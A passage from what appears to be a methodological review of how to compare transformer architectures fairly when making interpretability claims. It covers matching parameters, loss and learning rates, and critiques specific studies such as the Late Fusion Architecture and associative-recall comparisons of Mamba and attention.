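Matching parameters has its own drawback, because it changes the model's shape. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) held the parameter count of transformers constant while varying their depth. In one set, width fell from 1,440 in the one-layer model to 480 in the twelve-layer model, so, as the paper acknowledges, the series doesn't isolate depth. *SMELT* (2026) matches a looped model to an ordinary one in parameters, compute per token and key-value cache size, all within 4%, which required making the looped model narrower or shorter. *Looped Transformers* notes that the comparison therefore doesn't isolate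 the reuse of layers.

A comparison of heads can be unfair even when both models have the same number of weights. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, varied the number of heads from 4 to 16 while keeping the total width at 512, which leaves the number of weights almost unchanged. Their specialisation score, which measures how much attention patterns differ between heads, rose from 0.42 to 0.85. A new architecture with 16 heads would therefore have looked twice as specialised as a baseline with 4, whatever its attention rule. Matching the number and width of heads should come before matching the total number of weights.

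### Why equal loss asks a different question

Comparing models with equal loss, meaning they predict text equally well, helps guard against a new model being easy to interpret only because it has learned less. But loss is a result of training that the architecture affects, so matching it means changing something else about one of the models, such as its size or the length of its training.

In the notation used earlier, suppose the new architecture a₁ at size n has the same loss as the standard architecture a₀ at a smaller size n′. The recipe is constant and drops out. The matched-loss difference is then

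M(a₁, n) − M(a₀, n′) = [M(a₁, n) − M(a₀, n)] + [M(a₀, n) − M(a₀, n′)].

The first bracket is the effect of the architecture at a fixed size, and the second is the effect of size on standard models. Suppose the new model has 12 readable heads, a standard model of the same size has 10, and a smaller standard model with the same loss as the new one has 8. The difference is 2 heads at equal size and 4 at equal loss, and 2 of those 4 come from shrinking the baseline. If we matched the loss by stopping the baseline's training early instead, the second bracket would measure the effect of training length, and the difference at equal loss might change again.

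The matched-loss difference is still useful to someone who needs a model of a certain ability and wants the most readable one, but it doesn't measure the effect of changing only the architecture. Occasionally the losses agree without any adjustment, which removes the problem. Rizwan and colleagues found that their two softmax designs, trained with the same optimisation, had nearly the same loss curves, so differences in their attention could not be due to one having trained better.

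*LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that, with the data and tokenizer fixed, changing the architecture barely altered the relationship between a model's loss on one body of text and its loss on another, so two models with equal loss on one test set should have similar losses on others. Loss is a less reliable guide to performance on tasks. In the survey of looped models, a version that applied its layers twice had a higher loss than the ordinary transformer (2.808 against 2.782) but slightly higher average accuracy (42.6% against 42.3%).

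Researchers can avoid choosing a single point of comparison by training each architecture at several sizes and plotting its interpretability score against loss. If one architecture's curve lies above the other's wherever their losses overlap, that architecture is more interpretable throughout that range. If the curves cross, which one is more interpretable depends on the loss required. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses this approach and also compares circuits at similar loss.

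### A sizing example

In a standard transformer with six layers and a width of 384, each layer has four attention matrices, for queries, keys, values and output, with 384² = 147,456 weights each. If the feed-forward layer has the usual hidden width of 4 × 384 = 1,536, its two matrices add 2 × 384 × 1,536 = 1,179,648 weights. Each layer therefore has 1,769,472 weights, and the six layers have 10,616,832, excluding embeddings, biases and normalisation.

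Suppose a new attention rule drops the value and output projections, so that each head passes on its own slice of the token vectors unchanged. This removes 2 × 384² = 294,912 weights per layer, or 1,769,472 across all six layers. That is a sixth of the model's weights, and as many as one standard layer contains. If the new model is easier to interpret, its smaller size might be the reason.

The simplest remedy is to widen the feed-forward layer from 1,536 to 1,920 neurons. Each added neuron has 768 weights (384 incoming and 384 outgoing), so the 384 extra neurons restore exactly the 294,912 weights missing from each layer. One could also narrow the baseline's feed-forward layer to 1,152 neurons. Adding layers would not work as well, because the total shortfall equals 1.2 layers of the new kind (1,474,560 weights each), and extra depth can itself make new circuits possible. Making the whole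 model wider would change the embeddings and the size of each head.

In a model of this kind, each weight in these matrices takes part in one multiplication per token, so matching the number of weights also roughly matches the compute. This fails for looped models, which use the same weight several times. But the widened model has 25% more neurons than the baseline, and its feed-forward layers hold five times as many weights as its attention layers, compared with twice as many in the baseline. Training might move some of the computation from the heads into the neurons and leave the heads easier to interpret.

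It is therefore worth training both versions of the new model, with 1,536 and 1,920 neurons per layer. If the heads are easier to read than the baseline's in both versions, neither the missing weights nor the additional neurons can be the whole explanation. If they are easier to read in only one, the claim should be about the architecture combined with that number of neurons.

### The Late Fusion Architecture and its variants

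Kerce and Fox (2026), in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, present the Late Fusion Architecture (LFA), which splits the residual stream in two. One part, the token stream, contains the original token embeddings and never changes. The other starts at zero and accumulates the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers. The model adds the two streams at the end to predict the next token. According to Kerce and Fox, a standard transformer mixes information about position and meaning from the start, while the split keeps them separate and so makes the heads easier to interpret.

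The split mainly changes the values, which come from the original embeddings instead of the current residual stream. An LFA head can therefore move only a token's original embedding, not anything earlier layers have computed at its position. Queries, keys and feed-forward layers all read the sum of the two parts, which behaves like an ordinary residual stream. LFA also confines each head to its own channel.

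Kerce and Fox trained four models with six layers, six heads per layer and a width of 384 on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. Each model after the first adds one constraint to the previous model.

| Model | Added constraint | Parameters | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Std-T | none (standard transformer) | 22.2M | 1.8114 | |
| D-Cas | frozen token stream | 21.2M | 1.8399 | 0.0285 |
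| LFA | separate channels for the heads | 18.5M | 1.9063 | 0.0664 |
| CFM | separate channels in the feed-forward layers | 13.4M | 2.1019 | 0.1956 |

This is better than most work of its kind. It includes a standard baseline trained on the same stories for the same two epochs, and the intermediate variant D-Cas shows that freezing the token stream accounts for less than a third of LFA's extra loss. The experiments in *The Dual-Stream Transformer* lack such a baseline. Kerce and Fox compared ways of mixing the heads only in models with two streams, and compared one stream with two only in models with restricted mixing. Neither comparison includes the plain transformer, which has one stream and unrestricted mixing, so we don't know how much the two changes together worsen performance.

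The ladder is incomplete, though, because Kerce and Fox report a loss for D-Cas but no interpretability scores. They conclude that a frozen stream alone produces "no specialization" but give no figure to support this. The ladder therefore breaks down LFA's increase in loss by architectural change, but readers cannot tell whether the frozen stream or the separate channels changed the heads.

The models also shrink at every step. LFA has 18.5 million parameters, 3.7 million (17%) fewer than Std-T, and Kerce and Fox report no standard model of that size. By the arithmetic above, closing the gap would take about 800 more neurons per layer. Size could also account for some of CFM's higher loss, since CFM has 28% fewer parameters than LFA, though Kerce and Fox treat CFM as evidence that too much constraint breaks learning.

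It is also unclear exactly how the models differ. According to an appendix, all three models with a frozen stream lack value and output projections. At this width, omitting those projections should remove 1.77 million weights from D-Cas, but it is only 1.0 million smaller than Std-T. Either D-Cas has extra weights elsewhere or the appendix's description does not apply to it.

### Why head positions do not correspond

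Kerce and Fox looked for heads that resolve coreference, meaning that they link a pronoun to the noun it refers to. For each head, they counted how often a pronoun's strongest attention fell on the right noun. The best head in LFA, head 3 of layer 4, scored 48.3%. The best in Std-T, head 5 of layer 1, scored 46.9%. Kerce and Fox describe a test set of 29 cases, in which one case is worth 3.4 points, more than the whole gap. (A score of 46.9% is impossible with 29 cases. All the percentages fit a total of 145, where the gap would be two cases.)

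The large difference appeared when Kerce and Fox took LFA's five best heads, ranked by average attention to the right noun, and compared each with the head at the same layer and number in Std-T. Head 3 of layer 4 scores 48.3% in LFA and 6.9% in Std-T, and the other four pairs follow the same pattern. They state that Std-T's best heads are elsewhere, but still count it in LFA's favour that its specialist heads are in known places, whereas finding them in Std-T requires searching all 36 heads.

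But a head's number means nothing outside its own model. As Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, set out, the output of an attention layer is a sum over its heads:

MHA(X) = Σᵢ Aᵢ X W_V,i W_O,i

Here Aᵢ is the matrix of attention weights of head i, and W_V,i and W_O,i are its value and output matrices. The order of the terms does not affect the sum, so a layer with six heads can have them in 720 orders that all compute the same function. The random starting weights determine which order a training run produces. Researchers who merge separately trained models have to account for these differences in order. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) correlates the activity of the heads to work out which ones correspond before combining any weights.

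A head may even appear in a different layer from one run to the next. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 configurations of small language models, most with 50 seeds each, and paired each head with the one in another run whose attention patterns were most similar. In an eight-layer model, the best match within the same layer had an average similarity close to 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. When they searched all layers, some middle-layer heads had their best match in a neighbouring layer.

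Kerce and Fox compared the five best of LFA's 36 heads with the Std-T heads at the same positions, regardless of how well those heads did. The same comparison between two runs of one architecture would probably show a gap of similar size. Taking Std-T's best heads and comparing them with the LFA heads at the same positions would probably make LFA look weak. Knowing to look at head 3 of layer 4 is not an advantage of LFA either, because Kerce and Fox found it by ranking all 36 heads, and anyone who retrains LFA with another seed would have to rank them again.

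A sound comparison ranks the heads within each model and sets the two rankings side by side. According to an appendix, 12 heads score above 30% in LFA and 7 do in Std-T. Among the ten strongest heads in each model, average attention ranges from 0.179 to 0.323 in LFA and from 0.098 to 0.315 in Std-T. The top heads are about equally good in both models, but LFA has more good lower-ranked heads.

### The intervention result

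Kerce and Fox also tested whether tracking position and tracking meaning are separate functions in LFA. For each head, they compared the average attention from a pronoun to the correct noun when that noun comes last and when it comes first. The absolute difference between the two averages is the head's position-dependence score. They disabled the heads that scored above 0.075, which they called recency heads, and measured the effect on a semantic score. This score is the attention from the pronoun to the tool minus the attention to the container, averaged over 58 prompts such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it".

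| Model | Heads disabled | Score before | Score after | Share lost | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Std-T | 3 | only plotted | only plotted | | −0.298 |
| LFA | 7 | 0.0058 | 0.0008 | 86% | −0.158 |
| CFM | 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0068 | 66% | −0.672 |

Cohen's d is the change in the average divided by the standard deviation across prompts. In their abstract, Kerce and Fox contrast LFA's −0.158 with −0.672 "in baselines". The second figure belongs to CFM, which has all of LFA's constraints and one more, so it says nothing about standard attention. Std-T scored −0.298. The ratio that matters for the claim is therefore 1.9, not 4.2. (Even the identity of the third model is uncertain, since the plots of partial suppression label it DeBERTa, the name of a different architecture, where the text has CFM.)

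The raw scores suggest a different conclusion. LFA lost 86% of its semantic score, a larger share than CFM lost, and CFM's score after the intervention was still higher than LFA's before it. LFA's drop looks small in absolute terms because its score was low to begin with. On average, its pronouns gave only 0.6 percentage points more attention to the tool than to the container. Dividing by the standard deviation makes LFA's drop look smaller still because, judging from the table, its scores varied about 1.6 times as much across prompts as CFM's did. It is unclear whether Std-T lost a larger or smaller share than LFA, because Kerce and Fox show its raw scores only in a plot.

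Kerce and Fox also disabled more heads in LFA (seven) than in Std-T (three), which should count against LFA. They partly address this by also disabling the same number of top-ranked heads in each model. With one head disabled, LFA's semantic score rose by 0.002, while they report that Std-T's fell by about 0.008. But the top-ranked head in Std-T is head 5 of layer 1, its best coreference head, while the top-ranked head in LFA is in the last layer.

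That location matters because the semantic score consists of attention weights, and disabling a head can change the attention only of heads in later layers. Disabling a head in the last layer therefore can't change any other head's attention. Two of LFA's seven recency heads are in the last layer and three are in the one before it. Two of Std-T's three are in the first two layers, and almost everything else in the model depends on them. LFA would therefore tend to show less damage on this measure even if its functions were no more separate than Std-T's. Scoring the model's predicted words instead of its attention would avoid the problem.

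LFA's functions do not look very separate. Kerce and Fox present its best coreference head as tracking meaning regardless of position, but that head has the second-highest position-dependence score in the model, 0.23. It is therefore one of the seven recency heads they disabled for tracking position.

### What survives of the position result

The first claim in the abstract is that LFA keeps position-dependent heads in its final layers while the standard transformer (Std-T) loses them. The maximum scores given, 0.276 for LFA and 0.058 for Std-T, come from the last layer alone. In an appendix that shows the scores of all 36 heads, Std-T reaches 0.19 in layer 1 and 0.12 in layer 4, the fifth of its six layers. Across all layers, then, the highest scores differ by a factor of about 1.5, not 5, and position dependence does not vanish from the standard model by the third layer.

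LFA and Std-T still differ in the depth of their recency heads. Five of LFA's seven recency heads are in the last two layers, compared with one of Std-T's three. This comparison does not depend on how the heads are numbered, and Std-T is the right baseline for LFA.

Part of the result follows from the design. The frozen token stream is identical at every layer by definition, so positions must still be readable from it in layer 5. The attention patterns are a less obvious case. In a standard transformer, an early head can copy information about "key" to a later word, and a late head can read it there without attending to "key". In LFA, each position provides only the embedding of its own token, so a head at any depth that needs "key" must attend to "key" directly. One would therefore expect LFA's late heads to put more attention directly on nouns. The position-dependence score is a difference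 between two such attention weights, so it can be large only where at least one of them is large. The same reasoning may explain why LFA has more heads that score well on coreference.

However, the design does not force late heads to depend on word order. Their queries and keys read the combined stream, and training could have produced heads that attend to the right noun equally in both orders. Several late heads do depend on order, but this empirical finding rests on one model per architecture. Neither the main text nor the appendices mention repeated runs with different seeds.

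In a single run on TinyStories, a smaller model whose values come from the original embeddings had more late heads with order-dependent attention to nouns, and more heads that found the right noun, than a standard transformer. It had no clearly better coreference head, and its loss was 5% higher. The easiest way to learn more would be to compute the same scores for D-Cas, which already exists. If D-Cas also has late order-dependent heads, the frozen token stream is enough to produce them. Otherwise, the separate channels or the smaller size must play a part, and the next model to train would be a standard one with 18.5 million parameters.

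## Training the models on equal terms

After choosing the comparison models, a researcher can either train them all with the same recipe or tune the recipe separately for each architecture, with equal effort. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions, because a learning rate that works well for one architecture can work very badly for another.

### One recipe or equal tuning

The argument for a single recipe is that it removes a confound. If both models trained with the same learning rate, the learning rate can't explain why one has more readable heads, and the difference between the models is the effect E(r, n) defined earlier. A single recipe also takes less compute than tuning each model separately, and it stops researchers from tuning a design they favour for longer than its rival. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026)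 uses a single recipe to avoid the confound, but acknowledges that this disadvantages designs whose inventors recommend other settings.

The argument for tuning is that researchers usually develop a training recipe while working on one architecture, and it may be far from the best for another. In the gating experiment of Qiu and colleagues, doubling the learning rate barely affected the gated model but badly hurt the plain one. Anyone who had used only the higher rate would have compared a well-trained model with a poorly trained one. The models' internals would probably have differed too, since a model that hasn't learned a task won't have a circuit for it.

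Studies of optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights, show how large this error can be. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) compared two ways of applying weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. One keeps its strength constant, and the other weakens it as the learning rate falls. With the same settings for both, the second method's loss was lower by 0.0350 bits per byte of text. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each method, the advantage fell to 0.0026, so the first comparison had overstated it thirteenfold. The shared settings had applied too much weight decay for both methods, and this hurt the constant method more. The remaining advantage is probably real, since it appeared with all four seeds.

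*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a baseline that many papers on new optimisers had used. Changing only its learning rate made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as many of those papers had claimed. None of the ten alternative optimisers was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned baseline.

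For claims about internals, however, tuning each architecture separately brings back the recipe term of the earlier decomposition. Suppose a higher learning rate makes the heads of any transformer easier to read, and the new architecture trains best at a higher rate. The measured difference between the tuned models then includes the effect of the learning rate. Crediting that effect to the architecture is fair if the claim is about what users will find in practice, since training best at a high rate is arguably a property of the architecture, but not if the claim is that the attention rule itself makes heads readable.

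### Which settings to tune

*Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to decide which hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, need separate tuning. Its chapter *A scientific approach to improving model performance* sorts them by their role in an experiment.

| Role | Meaning | In a comparison of attention rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific | The experiment measures its effect | Attention rule |
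| Nuisance | A fair comparison requires tuning it separately for each scientific setting | Learning rate, often weight decay |
| Fixed | It stays the same throughout, which limits the conclusion | Data, tokenizer, type of optimiser, number of tokens |

A hyperparameter's role can depend on the experiment. If the question is whether more layers reduce a model's error, the number of layers is a scientific hyperparameter and the learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter, because the best rate generally depends on the architecture. The activation function can be fixed if the researcher accepts that the answer may hold only for that function.

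Fixing a training setting across architectures distorts the comparison more when that setting interacts strongly with architecture. But each additional setting to tune for each architecture enlarges the search, and with a limited number of runs the researcher may tune none of them well. For small transformers, it makes sense to start with the learning rate and add weight decay if there are enough runs.

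The playbook is about improving performance, so a study of internals also needs to choose its nuisance settings by validation loss, not by interpretability scores. Picking the learning rate that gives each architecture the most readable heads would favour lucky runs and whichever architecture had more runs to pick from.

### How to run the sweep

A researcher can avoid choosing between a shared recipe and separate tuning by training both architectures at the same series of learning rates and measuring interpretability in every resulting model.

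| Learning rate | Standard: loss | Standard: readable heads | New: loss | New: readable heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 1.95 | 6 | 2.05 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 1.85 | 9 | 1.94 | 11 |
| 0.003 | 1.88 | 11 | 1.88 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 2.40 | 4 | 1.91 | 12 |

At a shared learning rate of 0.01, the new model leads by 8 heads, mostly because the standard one has trained badly. With each model at its own best rate (0.001 for the standard one and 0.003 for the new one), the lead is 13 − 9 = 4. The standard model has 11 heads at 0.003, so 2 of those 4 heads come from the architecture (13 − 11) and 2 from the learning rate (11 − 9). The new model also leads by 2 at each of the three lower rates, where both models train properly, so 2 is the number to credit to the architecture. A paper that compared only one pair of models could have reported a lead of 8, 4 or 2, depending on the learning rates used.

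A fair sweep goes as follows:

1. Use the same range of learning rates for every architecture, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
2. Give every architecture the same number of runs.
3. If the best rate for any architecture is at the edge of the range, extend the range and run the new rates for all of them.
4. Choose each architecture's rate by its mean validation loss over several seeds, then train final models with new seeds.
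5. Report the loss and the interpretability score at every rate, including those at which training failed.

It is harder to give two architectures equal numbers of runs when one has a setting that the other lacks, such as the initial bias of a gate. *First Passage Attention* (2026) gives each method 24 runs. For methods with a second setting, it tests four values of that setting at three learning rates. Softmax attention has no such setting, so the paper tests it at twelve learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.1. This seems fair, and if anything it searches the learning rate, the setting that matters most, more thoroughly for the baseline.

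Following the rule about edges takes a lot of compute. Xin extended the grid for the smallest models, which had 1.9 million active parameters. At 15 million, the estimated best value for both methods still lay outside the range Xin tried. The tuned advantage at that size was 0.0051, about twice the figure for the small models. That result also rests on a single seed, so it is weak evidence that the advantage grows with size.

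New seeds are necessary because luck partly determines the winner of a search. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) trained each of four architectures at four learning rates with five seeds per rate, 80 runs in all. For each architecture, it then trained ten more models with new seeds at the rate that had the best average validation accuracy. It tested only these 40 final models, once each. An interpretability study should compare heads or features in the final models and use the tuning runs to show how accuracy varies with learning rate.

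Researchers should repeat the learning-rate search at each model size. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives losses for models that alternate Mamba layers with transformer layers. At a width of 256, the best learning rate was 0.003, with a loss of 3.615. At a width of 1,024, the best rate was 0.001, with a loss of 3.186, while 0.003 gave 3.559. Someone who reused the small model's learning rate would have concluded that quadrupling the width hardly reduced the loss.

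### Learning rates that an earlier study missed

A grid of learning rates can cover the right range and still miss the good values because its points are too far apart. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, found that this had distorted comparisons between attention and recurrent models such as Mamba, which rely on a fixed-size memory. They also include Hyena, which combines tokens through long convolutions (weighted sums over many positions).

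Their main test was associative recall. The model reads a sequence of keys, each followed by its value, and must then give the value that belongs to a certain key. Take the sequence

A 6 I 9 C 7 P 1 S 4 D 2

If the key is C, the answer is 7. Okpekpe and Orvieto used a harder version with several queries per sequence, so the correct answers for C, A and D are 7, 6 and 2. Any of the 8,192 possible tokens can be a key in one sequence and a value in another. Since the pairs are random, a model can't memorise them during training and has to look up each answer in the sequence. Induction heads do the same kind of lookup.

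The study took more than 3,000 training runs and about 20,000 GPU hours. Sequences ranged from 64 tokens with 4 pairs to 512 tokens with 64 pairs, and model widths ranged from 64 to 2,048. For each combination, Okpekpe and Orvieto trained with three seeds over a series of learning rates and reported the accuracy at the best rate.

Two-layer attention models solved the task at every width and over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena got almost nothing right at most learning rates but reached near-perfect accuracy within a narrow window. Arora and colleagues (2023) had used a coarser grid of learning rates, which missed some of these windows, and concluded that recurrent models can solve the task only if they are about as wide as the sequence is long. With the finer grid, Mamba solved sequences much longer than its width.

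Mamba failed to train with the coarser grid. Someone who used that grid to study internals might have found a recall circuit in the attention model and none in Mamba. The obvious but wrong explanation would have been that Mamba's design prevents such a circuit from forming.

On a second task, copying a string of tokens, the transformer similarly succeeded at many learning rates and Mamba at few. Mamba's results also depended on how Okpekpe and Orvieto matched its size to the transformer's.

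| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 12 | 1,024 | 150M | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80M | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150M | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150M | 100% |

Both of the larger Mamba models have as many parameters as the transformer. A researcher who matched the parameter count by adding layers would have reported that Mamba can hardly copy, while one who matched it by adding width would have reported that Mamba copies as well as attention.

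These results weaken earlier claims that Mamba fails at recall or copying because its memory is too small, at least for the lengths tested. But tuning did not close every gap. Hyena still did much worse than attention at small widths, and in one test where Mamba recalled 99% of the values, Hyena recalled 30% and another recurrent model, RWKV, 19%. Mathematically, a fixed-size memory can hold only so much information, so a recurrent model needs a larger memory to copy longer random strings, however well it trains. Okpekpe and Orvieto therefore go too far in arguing that the two kinds of model differ mainly in how they train and not in what they can express.

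*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) compares language models with 350 million parameters. With the common optimiser AdamW, the linear attention variants did best at a learning rate of 0.001 and softmax attention at 0.0003, and softmax attention was the most sensitive to the choice. A shared learning rate may therefore disadvantage the attention baseline rather than the new design.

### The result reverses with depth

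When Okpekpe and Orvieto reduced the models to a single layer, the attention model recalled only about 2% of the values, and widening it to 2,048 didn't help. Mamba still solved the task with a well-chosen learning rate. With two layers, even the narrowest attention model had solved the hardest version of the task.

Tuning can't explain why one-layer attention fails, because the reported accuracy is the best over all the learning rates tried. It more likely fails because induction heads need an earlier attention layer, which a one-layer model doesn't have. In the example above, that earlier layer would record at the position of 7 that C came just before it.

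Okpekpe and Orvieto trained one-layer attention models with a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, before the queries, keys or values. Adding it to only the keys or only the values raised accuracy from 2% to 99%, but adding it to only the queries left accuracy at 2%. Mamba normally contains such a convolution too, but reached 98% without one, so it must have another way of linking neighbours.

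Which architecture appears better at recall therefore depends on both depth and learning rate. Mamba looks better with one layer if its learning rate is well chosen. With two layers, attention looks better if Mamba's learning rate is poorly chosen, but both succeed with good learning rates and enough width. Even then, they may use different mechanisms, which only causal tests can reveal.

### The training objective is part of the recipe

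The learning rate affects how well a model achieves its objective, but researchers sometimes change the objective itself, which can be mistaken for a change of architecture. In *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) wanted models in which disabling a head has a clear and predictable effect. In ordinary transformers, the effect is often small because other components do the same job or compensate for the loss.

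Kerce trained two models with six layers and six heads per layer. Both have a frozen token stream, as in the Late Fusion Architecture, and a gate on the output of each head. The control learned in the usual way, by predicting the next token from the last layer. The other model also had to predict it from every earlier layer, using the same output matrix. If L₀ to L₅ are the prediction losses at the six layers, this model minimised

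L = L₅ + 0.1 × (L₀ + 2L₁ + 3L₂ + 4L₃ + 5L₄) / 6.

The five extra losses together have a quarter of the final loss's weight. After training, Kerce disabled pairs of heads in the last layer and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Task | Test cases | Heads disabled | With extra losses | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 8 | 4 and 5 | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
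| Gender of pronouns | 16 | 2 and 3 | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Pronoun puzzles | 50 | 4 and 5 | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

The two models have the same architecture and differ only in their loss function, although Kerce writes in the abstract that "the key finding is architectural". In the notation used earlier, the experiment compares M(a₁, r₁) with M(a₁, r₀), so any difference is a recipe term. The design is sensible for testing what the extra losses do in models of this kind. It can't show whether the frozen stream or the gates contribute anything, because both models have them.

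Kerce trained no plain transformer and notes in the paper's limitations that the control is already more constrained than a standard model. Training two plain transformers, one with the extra losses and one without, would test whether the losses have the same effect without the special architecture. If they do, the architecture would be unnecessary for this purpose.

The results are weak evidence even about the objective. Kerce chose the heads by their attention patterns but lists only one set of head numbers and disabled the same numbers in both models. Head numbers don't correspond between models, so heads 4 and 5 may handle capitalization in one model and something else in the control. Kerce may therefore never have disabled the control's capitalization heads. The claim that scaling these heads gives four times as much control over capitalization has the same problem.

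A heatmap in the paper supports this suspicion. Disabling heads 4 and 5 lowered the gender score by 3.3% in the control and by only 0.2% in the model with extra losses. The simpler reading is that these two heads do a different job in the control, though Kerce takes the result as a sign that functions are entangled there. The result also means that the extra losses do not make ablation effects larger in general. The same heatmap gives the capitalization effects as −2.7% and −0.7%, but the table gives them as −11.4% and −2.1%, and Kerce does not explain the discrepancy.

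The ratio of 23 for the pronoun puzzles means very little, because both of the effects it compares may be zero. Their 95% intervals run from −0.38% to 3.12% with the extra losses and from −0.12% to 0.23% in the control. The results varied much more from puzzle to puzzle with the extra losses (a standard deviation of 6.32% against 0.63%), which suggests that these two heads matter more in that model. But the heads could again have a different role in the control, which would also explain the difference.

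Kerce attributes the control's small effects to compensation by other components. When the disabled heads are in the last layer, few later components can compensate, since only that layer's feed-forward part comes after them. Other heads could still be doing the same work in parallel, but testing this would require disabling them too.

The other main difference Kerce reports between the models follows partly from how they were trained. With the extra losses, 26% of predictions had settled by the second layer, compared with 5% in the control. The extra losses train the early layers to make predictions, so those layers should predict better. The result confirms that the training worked, but does not show that the model has separate functional parts.

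### The same design with different training

Research on image models suggests that training can affect interpretability considerably even when the architecture hardly changes. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared six vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They extracted features from each model with a sparse autoencoder, then showed people example images with the regions a feature responds to highlighted. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image. Scores have a maximum of 100, and 50 is chance.

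| Model | Size | Trained on | Patch width in pixels | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Small | Labelled images | 16 | 80.3 |
| ViT-B | Base | Labelled images | 16 | 86.0 |
| DINOv2 | Base | Images alone | 14 | 71.0 |
| DINOv3 | Base | Images alone | 16 | 79.6 |
| CLIP | Base | Images with text | 16 | 79.7 |
| SigLIP | Base | Images with text | 16 | 71.4 |

Among the five base-size models, scores range from 71 to 86. In a second test, participants described features in their own words, and ViT-B again scored higher than the other four. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people, so the differences probably don't come from a few careless participants.

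The architectures match only roughly. DINOv2 has smaller patches, which gives it 256 per image instead of 196. Colin and colleagues also read features from the second-to-last layer of the supervised models, the last layer of the DINO models, and the output of the image encoder in CLIP and SigLIP. Patch size can't fully explain the gap in scores, because SigLIP has the same patches as ViT-B and scores almost 15 points lower. The choice of layer might explain some of the gap, and reading features from several layers of every model would show how much.

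It is also unclear which part of the training matters. The models differ in both data and objective, and Colin and colleagues list training data among the factors they did not examine. CLIP and SigLIP both learned from images with text, but their scores differ by 8 points. The study also selected features by their importance for classifying photographs, which may have favoured the supervised models because they were trained on a similar task. It used one released model per recipe, so how much the score would vary across seeds is unknown.

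The study does show that models of similar design can differ by 15 points on a human test of interpretability. A 10-point gain on such a test would be hard to credit to a new attention rule if the training objective or data had also changed.

### When to stop training

Two models trained with the same recipe may be at different stages of development when training ends. Suppose a standard model and a modified one both end up with ten readable heads, but the modified model has all ten after 2,000 steps and the standard one only after 4,000. A researcher who stops both at 2,500 steps might find ten heads in the modified model and three in the standard one. The architecture causes that difference, but only by making the heads form sooner. Stopping later can also mislead if heads fade in one of the models, as some induction heads did in OLMoE.

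A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is also a poor substitute for a shorter run. Most recipes lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and a model can change a good deal during that phase. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times while the learning rate falls, so a ranking halfway through may not match the final one. The ranking also changed with the length of training. Muon was the best optimiser when models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, but Kron and Soap overtook it at 160. Researchers who want to know what a model looks like after 2,000 steps of training should use a schedule that ends there.

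Stopping each model separately creates another difference between them. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* ends training once validation accuracy exceeds 99%, or after 50 passes through the data. This saves time and does little harm when accuracy is the outcome. In a study of internals, however, an architecture that learns quickly would get less training, so its circuits would have less time to change after it has learned the task. Keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score has a similar effect. It is better to run every model to the end of the schedule.

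Loss curves alone can't show when a structure forms. In Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer attention model, the loss changed suddenly, as it does when deeper models form induction heads, but accuracy did not improve. They suggest that training was pushing the model toward induction heads, which it couldn't form without a second layer. That is possible, but confirming it would require examining the heads during training.

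The remedy is to save checkpoints of both models at the same steps, with more early on when circuits form quickly, and to measure interpretability at each. It helps to plot the scores against training tokens and then against loss. If the curves differ in the first plot but coincide in the second, the new architecture learns faster but is no easier to interpret at a given loss. If they differ in both, faster learning can't fully explain the difference.

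Godbole and colleagues advise checking whether models are still improving when training ends, and the same check applies to interpretability scores. If performance or the interpretability score is still changing at the last checkpoint, the difference between the models depends on when the researcher stopped training. The researcher can then train for longer or limit the claim to models trained for that number of tokens.

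## Tracing a difference to one component

If two models trained the same way differ internally, the cause is probably the architecture. But architectures usually differ from each other in several ways. Mamba-2, for instance, has a fixed-size memory in place of attention and a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, so it differs from a transformer in at least two ways. Allen-Zhu acknowledges that an initial comparison of several designs was uncontrolled because Mamba-2 and a similar model, Gated DeltaNet, had built-in convolutions, while the transformers and a simpler memory model, gated linear attention (GLA), did not.

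Even the name of a small variant can cover two changes. In later work at up to 8 billion parameters, Allen-Zhu compares an ordinary transformer with "LlamaCanon", which adds convolutions and applies its position encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions. LlamaCanon has a higher main benchmark average at every size, but the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes.

### Adding a part and removing it

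To test whether a part matters, one can add it to the baseline or remove it from the new architecture, in both cases before training. Let M(x, y) be the measured property. Here x is 1 if the model has the part and 0 if it doesn't, and y is 1 if the model has all the other changes that make up the new architecture. The baseline is then M(0, 0) and the new architecture is M(1, 1), and the two tests measure

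gain from adding = M(1, 0) − M(0, 0)
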